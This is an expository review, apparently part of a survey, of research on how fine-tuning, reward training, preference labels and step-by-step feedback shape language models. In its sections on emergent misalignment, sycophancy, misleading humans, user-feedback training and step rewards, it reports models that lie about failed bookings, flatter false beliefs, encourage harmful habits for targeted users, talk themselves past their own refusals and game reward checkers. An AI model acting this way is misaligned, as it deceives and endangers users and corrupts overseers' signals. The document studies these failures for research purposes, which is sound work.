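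One experiment in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a small network that was shown a handwritten digit. If the digit was odd, any odd digit was a correct answer, and likewise for even digits. Two versions of the network were fine-tuned on different distributions over these correct labels. They kept different amounts of their earlier ability, but both kept less than a version trained with rewards.

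Liang and colleagues then asked how a teacher who is never wrong can cause errors on an old task. They analysed a simple classifier that can express each of two meanings in several wordings and outputs the wording with the highest score. Suppose the right answer to an old question about two drugs is "unsafe", and every wording of "unsafe" scores 1.0 while every wording of "safe" scores 0.7. The demonstrations for a new task are all correct, but they always express "safe" as "Yes, that's fine" and express "unsafe" in many ways. If fine-tuning on them also raises the score of "Yes, that's fine" by 0.5 on the old question, that wording scores 1.2 and the classifier wrongly answers that the drugs are safe.

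They prove that fine-tuning can cause errors in this way, at least over a limited period of training, when the teacher favours a particular wording more strongly for one meaning than for the other. Reward training causes no such errors if the reward depends only on meaning and the model starts without a preferred wording. The proof covers a linear classifier with exact updates, so it identifies a possible cause of forgetting in chatbots but doesn't show how important that cause is.

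The same paper shows that reward training lags furthest behind fine-tuning when the model is least likely to be correct. Both methods move the classifier's choice of meaning in the same direction, but the reward step equals the fine-tuning step multiplied by the probability that the model is already correct. If that probability is 5%, reward training moves the classifier one-twentieth as far.

Developers can try to get the benefits of both by fine-tuning on new examples while mixing in some of the model's own answers to old questions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this over a sequence of eight tasks. They measured forgetting as the average change in accuracy between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence:

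forgetting score = average of (final accuracy on a task − accuracy just after learning it)

The average leaves out the last task, and a negative score means that the model forgot.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Overall accuracy | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each task in turn | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| Adding the original answers to old questions | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| Matching a teacher copy of the model | 61.2 | −1.0 |
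| Adding the model's own best answers to old questions | 65.5 | −2.3 |

The third method forgot least but ended with lower accuracy than the fourth, mainly because it scored only 28 on summarising meetings, compared with the fourth's 64. It may have forgotten least because it had learned less to begin with.

These figures need independent confirmation. With ordinary fine-tuning, the published scores of two Qwen models differ by exactly 0.40 points on five of the eight tasks. With the method that adds the model's own best answers, they differ by exactly 2.08 points on five tasks. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

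Chen and colleagues also report that adding the model's low-scoring answers was worse than adding the original ones. They take this as evidence that the benefit comes from using on-policy answers. But the low-scoring answers also came from the model, so the result suggests that answer quality matters at least as much.

### What examples teach besides their content

In the arithmetic game in Ren and colleagues' experiment, the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. The game contains no science or programming, yet training on it raised the model's science score from 44.1% to 53.0% and its coding score from 37.5% to 43.8%. The examples probably taught the model general habits, such as trying an approach, noticing that it fails and going back. Such habits can also affect what the model learns from later reward training. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*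 (2026) points out that reward training samples answers from the fine-tuned model, so the choice of examples affects which successful answers it can find.

Training that teaches persistence can also make a model less safe. Ren and colleagues tested three models for safety, and training on maths examples with full reasoning made all three much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The same answers without the exploratory reasoning had a far smaller effect, so the maths itself was not the main cause. Before training, the models often refused at once, but afterwards they might begin with a warning, reason that the information could be "for educational purposes", and then provide it. Such rationalisations appeared in 6% of responses from the base model, 31% after training without the exploratory reasoning and 67% after training with it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to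 work around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one of them.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, is the best-known case of examples teaching more than their content. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AIs should rule over humans, or gave dangerous suggestions to a user who was bored. The original model almost never did this.

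In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The code in the answers was the same, but the model trained on these exchanges showed almost no misalignment. The stated purpose affected what the model learned because it changed what the code implied about its author. An assistant that hides a flaw in someone's program is probably malicious or careless, while one that supplies a flaw on request may be helping a teacher. Similar reasoning about human demonstrators appears in the theory of showing and doing.

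Later work supports this kind of explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a pattern of activity inside the model associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern increased misalignment, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. Rewarding a model for bad answers also produced misalignment, so demonstrations are not the only cause. In the original experiments, open models trained on insecure code often became incoherent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) addressed this problem by training on narrow sets of harmful advice, for example on medicine, which made even small models misaligned while nearly all their answers remained coherent.

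### From model teachers to human ones

Most of the demonstrations in these studies came from language models, and most of the rewards came from programs that checked answers. Only Ren and colleagues' last training set contained solutions that people wrote. Training on these solutions, which lacked long reasoning, lowered the model's scores on eight of the nine benchmarks for reasoning and general abilities. Training on model-written answers to the same questions, also without long reasoning, raised its scores on all nine.

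The human solutions in this comparison came from an existing collection and were often short, sometimes with steps missing, while the researchers kept only the model answers that passed a check. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are worse teachers, and the result may not hold for people who explain each step. To separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of their quality, researchers would need to compare equally complete and accurate answers from people and models.

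The advantage of familiar examples probably carries over to human teachers, and may matter more with them because people's wording is likely to be further from the learner's than another model's is. The remedy of supplying far more examples is less practical with human teachers. At ten minutes each, 138,000 answers would take 23,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. By comparison, InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

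Corrections may be a more practical use of people's time. An expert who changes one wrong sentence in the learner's draft leaves most of the text unchanged, so the corrected answer should stay close to the learner's usual style, though none of these experiments tested that.

The case for reward training is also weaker when people supply the reward. Liang and colleagues' result requires a reward that ignores wording, such as one from a program that checks a final number. People who compare two correct answers may prefer the warmer or more confident one, and the policy will learn that preference through the reward model.

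## Experiments on preference labels and the learning of agreement

Suppose a user writes, "I take lisinopril, and I'm fairly sure ibuprofen is fine with it." One answer warmly agrees, and another explains the risk to the kidneys. A contractor without medical training might prefer the first because it is friendlier or because they share the user's belief, but the label records only which answer they preferred. A reward model has to predict such labels from the text, which usually shows whether an answer agrees with the user but often not whether it is true. The model may therefore predict the labels better by scoring agreement highly, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to agree with users.

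### What early preference data rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first tested five assistants of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five had learned from human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that the feedback caused this behavior.

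The team therefore examined 15,000 comparisons that people had made for Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, which made it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

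Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of what people preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. The estimates depend on GPT-4's descriptions, so if those didn't record that an agreeable answer was false, the analysis couldn't account for it.

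The researchers also tested whether a reward model would score agreeing answers above corrections. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write a persuasive answer agreeing with each, using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because it gave higher scores to detailed answers and the bare correction had no detail. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

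Both figures are for a reward model that Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Human crowdworkers, who had no internet access, compared only the agreeing answers and the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers weren't the users who had stated the false beliefs, so when they preferred an agreeing answer, they had probably been convinced rather than flattered.

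Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Reinforcement learning made the policy more likely to repeat a user's mistakes and to praise work the user liked. The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling, in which they sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often, so stronger optimisation against an imperfect reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy.

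### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. They begin with comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two learned rewards is:

r(agree) − r(correct) = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that a person prefers the agreeing answer. The agreeing answer's reward is one point higher than the other answer's if people choose it 73% of the time, and one point lower if they choose it 27% of the time.

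With many possible answers, the average difference in reward is the average of these logarithms, so the kind of answer that wins more often can still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth recommends a dangerous dose and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average reward is 0.09 points lower than the correction's because the dangerous answer loses so heavily.

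This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. It also assumes that people's choices follow the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where they don't, and the learned reward favours correction even though the average is positive.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might favour agreement because it seems more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, labels should be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when chatbot users rate replies. They did not test this conjecture.

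### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Training a policy on this biased reward reweights the starting model's answers by exp(λ × reward), as before. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief with probability p, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. After training:

P(agree) = p × exp(λ) / (p × exp(λ) + 1 − p)

| Agreement before training | After, λ = 1 | After, λ = 2 | After, λ = 5 |
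|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

At λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, whatever the model's starting rate. This raises the rate much more in a model that agrees half the time than in one that almost never does. Optimisation amplifies a tendency the starting model already has. A low starting rate gives only partial protection, because strong optimisation can still raise agreement from 1% to 60%.

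The tendency to agree with users may start before models are trained on preference labels. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, covering the stages from pretraining to release. Models that had only been pretrained seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training dropped answers to some extent. That further training includes supervised fine-tuning, so preference labels may not be the only cause.

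Yao and colleagues also found that when the user's objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. The p in the formula is therefore the rate of agreement after the user has stated a belief, and the model's earlier confidence may not predict it well.

The fixed one-point advantage is a simplification. Suppose instead that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually clear, score 3. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections average 0.3. A model that starts at 50% agreement rises to 55% at λ = 0.5 but falls to 15% at λ = 2, because stronger optimisation concentrates on the clearest corrections. Similarly, if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive, strong optimisation can increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average. Shapira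 and colleagues prove that the difference in average reward determines the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

### Testing the mechanism on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on questions with known answers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the answer the assistant had just given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. All three had learned from human comparisons, but no people judged answers in the experiment.

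Corrective answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next applied best-of-N sampling to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one. The paper plots the size of these changes but tests only their direction, so it doesn't show whether the formula predicts how much a real model's sycophancy will change.

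The 30–40% figure may also reflect style. To get agreeing answers, the researchers instructed the model not to admit that the user might be wrong. This probably made those answers sound more confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Also, in about 1,800 of their roughly 8,300 prompts, the user suggests the correct answer. Rewarding agreement isn't a mistake in those cases, so if the figure includes them, it doesn't measure only sycophancy.

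### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the one-point example, the right penalty is one point, which cancels the advantage and returns the model to its starting rate. When rewards vary, the penalty for a prompt is:

penalty = max(0, (1/λ) × log(M₁ / M₀))

M₁ is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. This penalty removes the amplification. Among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, it gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result.

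The penalty doesn't remove the original tendency, so a model that agreed with false beliefs half the time before training still does so afterwards. Developers also need to know during training which users are wrong. If they know this reliably, they could often reward correct answers directly instead. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, but a single shared one is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

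A program also has to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the kind correctly 57.8% of the time, although the kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. A detector built around one kind might therefore miss another. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) write in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy hasn't evaluated how people perceive the answers, so there is also little evidence that detectors flag what users would find sycophantic.

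Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward during best-of-N sampling. No one has measured whether the smallest possible correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Judges with little time

Models can also win approval by means other than agreement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that training could make wrong answers more convincing. They applied RLHF to small models for reading comprehension and programming, then gave people three minutes to check each reading answer and ten to check each program. People approved more of the trained models' answers, although accuracy had barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

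A later re-examination undermined much of this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

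Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with full passages and a newer model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text accounts for much of the failure to learn, but the original fall in accuracy seems to have depended on other details too.

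Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. People accepted more wrong answers from the original models, so the 2024 result still describes what can happen when a reward model cannot check the facts, but it is a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Approval from users

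*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had succeeded. Others wanted encouragement for harmful habits, such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to provide it.

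The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for doing so. The prompts contained hints about each user's personality, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who would reward it while behaving normally with the rest. The majority doesn't prevent this because the RLHF formula reweights the answers to each prompt separately. If the model can recognise the 2% from their prompts, ratings from the other 98% need not affect how it treats them. Such behaviour is also easy to miss, since a test with 100 randomly chosen users would include two of these users on average, and none about 13% of the time.

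The experiment can't show how many real users would reward harmful answers. The broader concern is no longer limited to simulations. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, and a 2026 study in *Science* documented sycophancy in eleven chatbots.

### Labels that say "this is wrong"

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that asking people what is wrong with an answer is structurally safer than asking which answer is better. Whether an answer is better depends on who is asking and on many qualities at once, so a model may learn agreement as a substitute for quality. Errors, in Cheng's view, are distinct, checkable and finite in number. Cheng reasons that each prohibition permanently rules out some answers, so with enough prohibitions, the remaining answers should be acceptable.

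The paper contains no new experiments. Its strongest support is a result Cheng reports for negative sample reinforcement, which lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly rewarding right ones and matched PPO and GRPO on maths benchmarks. This is evidence that penalties can be enough when the labels are reliable. Maths labels are reliable because a program can check each answer against a known solution. But a contractor who believes ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril may mark the correction as the error, and changing the question doesn't remove that bias.

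Errors also depend on context more than the argument implies. "Take ibuprofen for your headache" is reasonable advice for many people but can be bad advice for a particular user. A comparison also already contains a negative judgement, since "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" are the same label under the Bradley–Terry formula. The more important difference may be between judging an answer on its own and judging it against another.

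Negative labels also leave out any error the judge doesn't notice. Suppose a model corrects a user 40% of the time, agrees crudely 40% of the time and agrees subtly 20% of the time. Judges spot only the crude agreement, and training removes it while keeping the other two kinds of answer in the same proportion. The model now corrects the user 67% of the time and agrees subtly 33% of the time. This is an improvement, because total agreement has fallen from 60%, but the subtle agreement that judges miss has risen from 20%.

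Cheng cites Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad, as support for negative labels. But when Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with KTO, simulated users in the booking task gave honest reports of failure a thumbs-down, which pushed the chatbot towards lying. The training also used positive ratings, so the experiment didn't test negative labels alone.

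Cheng also claims that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences because Anthropic trained it on written principles that are mostly prohibitions, but the results the paper cites from Sharma and colleagues don't support this. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 was the least affected when users suggested wrong answers. The reward model for Claude 2 also used human preferences for helpfulness, so Claude isn't an example of training on prohibitions alone.

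Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still require positive preferences. A chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines says nothing false about ibuprofen, but it doesn't help the user either.

Researchers could test the central claim by asking one group of people to mark errors in a set of answers and a similar group to choose between the same answers. They could then train a model on each set of labels and count how often each model agrees with false beliefs. Cheng instead proposes comparing the length, information density and sycophancy of more and less capable models, but this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the labels.

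## Experiments on step-by-step and written feedback

A final mark or preference label applies to a whole answer and doesn't show which parts earned it. Researchers call the problem of identifying those parts credit assignment. Suppose a chatbot calculates a child's medicine dose in ten steps. In step 7, it converts grams to milligrams by multiplying by 100 instead of 1,000, so the final dose is wrong.

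| Feedback | Example | What the learner must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Final mark | "Wrong" | Which of the ten steps is at fault |
| Mark on each step, up to the first mistake | Steps 1 to 6 right, step 7 wrong | What is wrong with step 7 and what should replace it |
| Written comment | "Step 7 multiplies by 100, but a gram is 1,000 milligrams" | How to redo step 7 and the later steps that depend on it |

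When only the final answer is graded, GRPO gives every word of a response the same credit. If a ten-step dose calculation goes wrong at step seven and gives the wrong dose, training makes all ten steps less likely, including the six correct ones before the mistake. The model can still eventually learn which step was wrong, because the correct steps also appear in correct solutions.

Finding the faulty step from a final mark takes longest on hard problems. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. A mark of "wrong" then raises the probability that a particular step is faulty from 10% to 15%. If each step is right only 70% of the time, 97% of solutions fail, and the same mark raises the probability only from 30% to 31%. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Let's Verify Step by Step*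 that a negative final mark gives little information when most solutions contain an error.

### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths. They counted wrong final answers and asked people to look for mistakes in the reasoning behind right ones. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The first two rows below use the most common answer, while in the other two a reward model helped to choose the answer.

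| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on final marks | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on people's step marks | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The best-known finding, from the first two rows, is that rewarding final answers led to about as many right answers as imitation but much more faulty reasoning. One solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". However, these rows compare reward training with imitation, not final marks with step marks. The last two rows come closer to that comparison, but their difference is well within the disagreement between the human judges. The reward model for step marks also started as a copy of the one for final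 marks, so it had learned from both.

The reward model trained on final marks agreed with people's step marks 85% of the time, but with the final marks only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the model than calculating the answer. They warn that this finding may not carry over from maths to tasks where bad behaviour can produce a good result. For example, a model could manipulate users into reporting that they are satisfied.

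Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder maths problems and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a model based on GPT-4. The resulting reward model scored a solution by multiplying together its estimates that each step was right:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The reward model trained on step-by-step feedback scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60, and if one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.13. Choosing among many solutions to each problem, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, it picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

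The two reward models had learned from different solutions, because the ones people marked were mostly convincing but wrong. To compare the two kinds of feedback on identical data, Lightman and colleagues used the large step-marking model instead of people to label solutions for smaller reward models. The models trained on step marks again did better, at every amount of data.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the earlier study mainly to scale. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, and in the like-for-like test a few step marks did about as well as many final marks. The later study's harder problems probably also made final marks less informative. But the two studies used step marks differently. Lightman and colleagues used them only to select among finished solutions, while Uesato and colleagues trained a policy on them. That policy got 12.9%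 of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% when it trained on the reward model for final marks.

### Step marks when a program can check the answer

Even when a program can check final answers, marking each step could help by giving partial credit. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes five attempts, all five fail 77% of the time. When that happens, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from marks on the final answers alone.

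*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) tested this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school maths. A program compared the model's intermediate results with those in a reference solution and rewarded the model according to the share of steps that matched. The researchers mixed this reward with one for the final answer in different proportions. For three of the mixtures, they examined the model's reasoning on 45 questions.

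| Share of the reward that came from steps | Right final answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0% | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards clearly raised accuracy here. Training on steps alone made the reasoning less valid, according to the researchers' table, although they claim the opposite in their abstract. Giving the final answer a 10% share of the reward seems to have prevented this decline, but the sample was 45 questions, so the 22% and 60% figures represent only 10 and 27 solutions.

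Larger models may gain less from step-by-step feedback, because they already solve more of the problems and can learn about steps from marks for the final answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to judge solutions step by step but rewarded only its overall verdict, and its judgements of individual steps improved too. A program can also label a step by having the model finish the solution many times from that point. If eight of ten attempts succeed from step 6 but none from step 7, step 7 probably contains the error. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that such labels can be less reliable than those from people or language-model judges.

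Researchers disagree about whether a reward model that scores each step can replace checking the final answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that rewards from a step-checking model trained without known answers produced better results on competition maths than rewards based on checking the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) advises against relying mainly on such reward models, because the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors.

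More detailed feedback also helps when the final answer is too easy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked an action. The model nearly always named the decision correctly, so rewarding only correct decisions gave it nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps, and the accuracy score of its explanations went from 0.73 to 0.71. When a program checked exactly which facts had mattered to the decision, the score rose to 0.87, averaged over two runs.

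### Human searches as a guide

In some tasks, nobody can mark a single step right or wrong. For example, when someone looks for a small sign in a large photograph, a good next place to look depends on where they have already looked. In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded how people searched. Annotators answered 1,104 questions about detailed images while a program logged where they pointed and zoomed. The researchers then condensed each log into a written list of the places inspected and what each revealed.

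The model being trained never saw these lists. It searched the image itself by zooming in on regions, and a language model that can read images compared its search with the person's. The reward was:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × (quality of the search, from 0 to 1)

A good search that ends in a wrong answer gets no reward. But if all eight attempts at a question are right, the reward can still rank them, whereas grading only the final answers would score them equally.

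| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (answers without zooming) | 40.1% |
| Imitation of recorded searches | 31.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for right answers | 34.0% |
| The same, with searches judged without a human example | 36.4% |
| The same, with searches judged against a person's search of the same image | 44.3% |
| The same, with searches judged against a person's search for another question | 28.6% |

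Most of the gain over final marks came from the human searches rather than the judge's general idea of a good search. The last row shows how much harm a mismatched guide can do. The full method beat final marks by 2.5 to 10.3 percentage points on all four models tested.

Two of the paper's other claims are less secure. Chen and colleagues argue that rewarding only answers makes searching worse, because accuracy on the hardest benchmark rose from 6.6% to 8.5% while the quality of the searches behind right answers fell. Those percentages fit 7 and 9 right answers out of 106, too few to establish a trend. They also report that later training on final marks helped a model 6.7 times as much if it had first trained on human searches. The starting scores supposedly come from one pass through the data, but five of the six are identical to scores reported elsewhere in the paper for three passes, which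 suggests a mistake.

### Training on written comments

A comment can explain a fault as well as locate it, but the user of a finished chatbot won't supply one with every question. The model therefore has to learn to give the improved answer without the comment. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, did this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
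2. A judge scores the answer and writes a comment on it.
3. The model reads the question and the comment and writes a revision, which the judge also scores.
4. GRPO compares drafts and revisions in one group and makes the better ones more likely in response to the question alone.

Suppose two drafts score 0.2 and 0.4, and their revisions score 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO's formula gives them credits of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the model learns to write first drafts more like the revisions. If a comment had misled the model, the revision would have scored badly and become less likely. The researchers separately trained the model to use comments well.

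The method was applied to Qwen3-VL-8B on ten tasks that involve imitating or understanding people, such as playing a character, negotiating or predicting a pupil's mistake. The feedback came from AI models, not people. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was the judge for nine tasks, and the larger GPT-5.4 was the judge for the tenth.

| Model | Average over ten tasks | Negotiation and other social skills |
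|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.533 | 0.277 |
| Trained on scores alone | 0.678 | 0.423 |
| Trained on scores and comments | 0.726 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.469 | 0.310 |

Scores alone produced three-quarters of the improvement. Adding comments brought further gains on eight of the ten tasks, the largest of which, from 0.47 to 0.61, was in matching a person's writing style. Each task had only 100 test questions, so small differences on a single task may be due to chance. The revisions also gave the model extra answers to learn from, and the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of those answers from that of the comments.

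The better answers come from the same model after it has read the comment, so this is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. Another form, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), keeps the original draft and uses the informed copy to predict each next word in it. In the dose example, the model might give "100" a probability of 90% in step 7, while the copy that has read the comment gives it 5%. Training makes that word much less likely and hardly changes steps 1 to 6, where the two copies agree. A single comment can therefore solve much of the credit assignment problem without anyone marking the steps.

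This worked poorly when Sun and colleagues tried it on the social-skills task. Versions of SDPO without GRPO collapsed on most measures, though not on keeping secrets. Adding GRPO helped, but the combination still did worse than training on the revisions. The comments in this test gave subjective advice about a conversation, so the result may not apply to comments that identify a definite error, such as a wrong conversion.

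### The cost of detail

Detailed feedback takes more work to give, so Lightman and colleagues asked people to stop at the first mistake. This takes little longer than judging the whole solution if nobody knows the answer in advance. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step marks remain expensive and are hard to define where a step is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If a chatbot asks about a user's other medicines before answering a question about ibuprofen, one annotator may mark this as a good step and another as a delay.

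Step marks can also push a model toward the teacher's method. Suppose the reference solution calculates 15% of 80 as 0.15 × 80 = 12. A model that adds 10% (8) and 5% (4) also gets 12, but its 8 and 4 don't appear in the reference. A reward for matching steps would teach the model to abandon this sound method and may discourage it from trying others. HaPRL's reward is more flexible because the judge does not require the model to repeat the person's exact actions.

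A policy may also learn to produce steps that score well without improving the solution. When *ScalePRM* rewarded the share of steps that were correct, models split simple operations into many small steps. With one mistake, going from ten steps to twenty raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95. Under another scoring rule, models put the whole solution into a single step, which scored 1 out of 1. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, favours short solutions, since twenty steps at 95% each score 0.36.

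Arunkumar and colleagues could measure this kind of failure exactly. In one experiment, they rewarded explanations if the facts cited were enough to determine the security program's decision. Adding irrelevant facts never makes a sufficient explanation insufficient, so the model learned to include them. One explanation cited eight facts when three were enough. The flawed checker's score reached 0.94, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

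Even a flawless check of a model's written steps covers only the text. Uesato and colleagues caution that this text need not match the internal process that produced the answer, so rewarding good steps may improve the written reasoning without improving the process. As of September 2026, OpenAI hides a model's written reasoning from the automated graders during reinforcement learning. This prevents the graders from rewarding the model for making its reasoning look good, but also from identifying faulty steps.

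## Studies of who gives the feedback and how they are asked

The same answers can produce a different training signal if a developer shows them to different people or asks the same people a slightly different question.

### Experts who disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained professionals would agree more often. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then worked alone. Each scored 360 answers that four chatbots had given to invented messages about mental-health problems, using a scale from 1 to 5 for each of eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

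The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and they treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The overall value was 0.27. The highest was 0.30, for active listening, and the lowest was 0.09, for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its own limits. Boundaries also scored −0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

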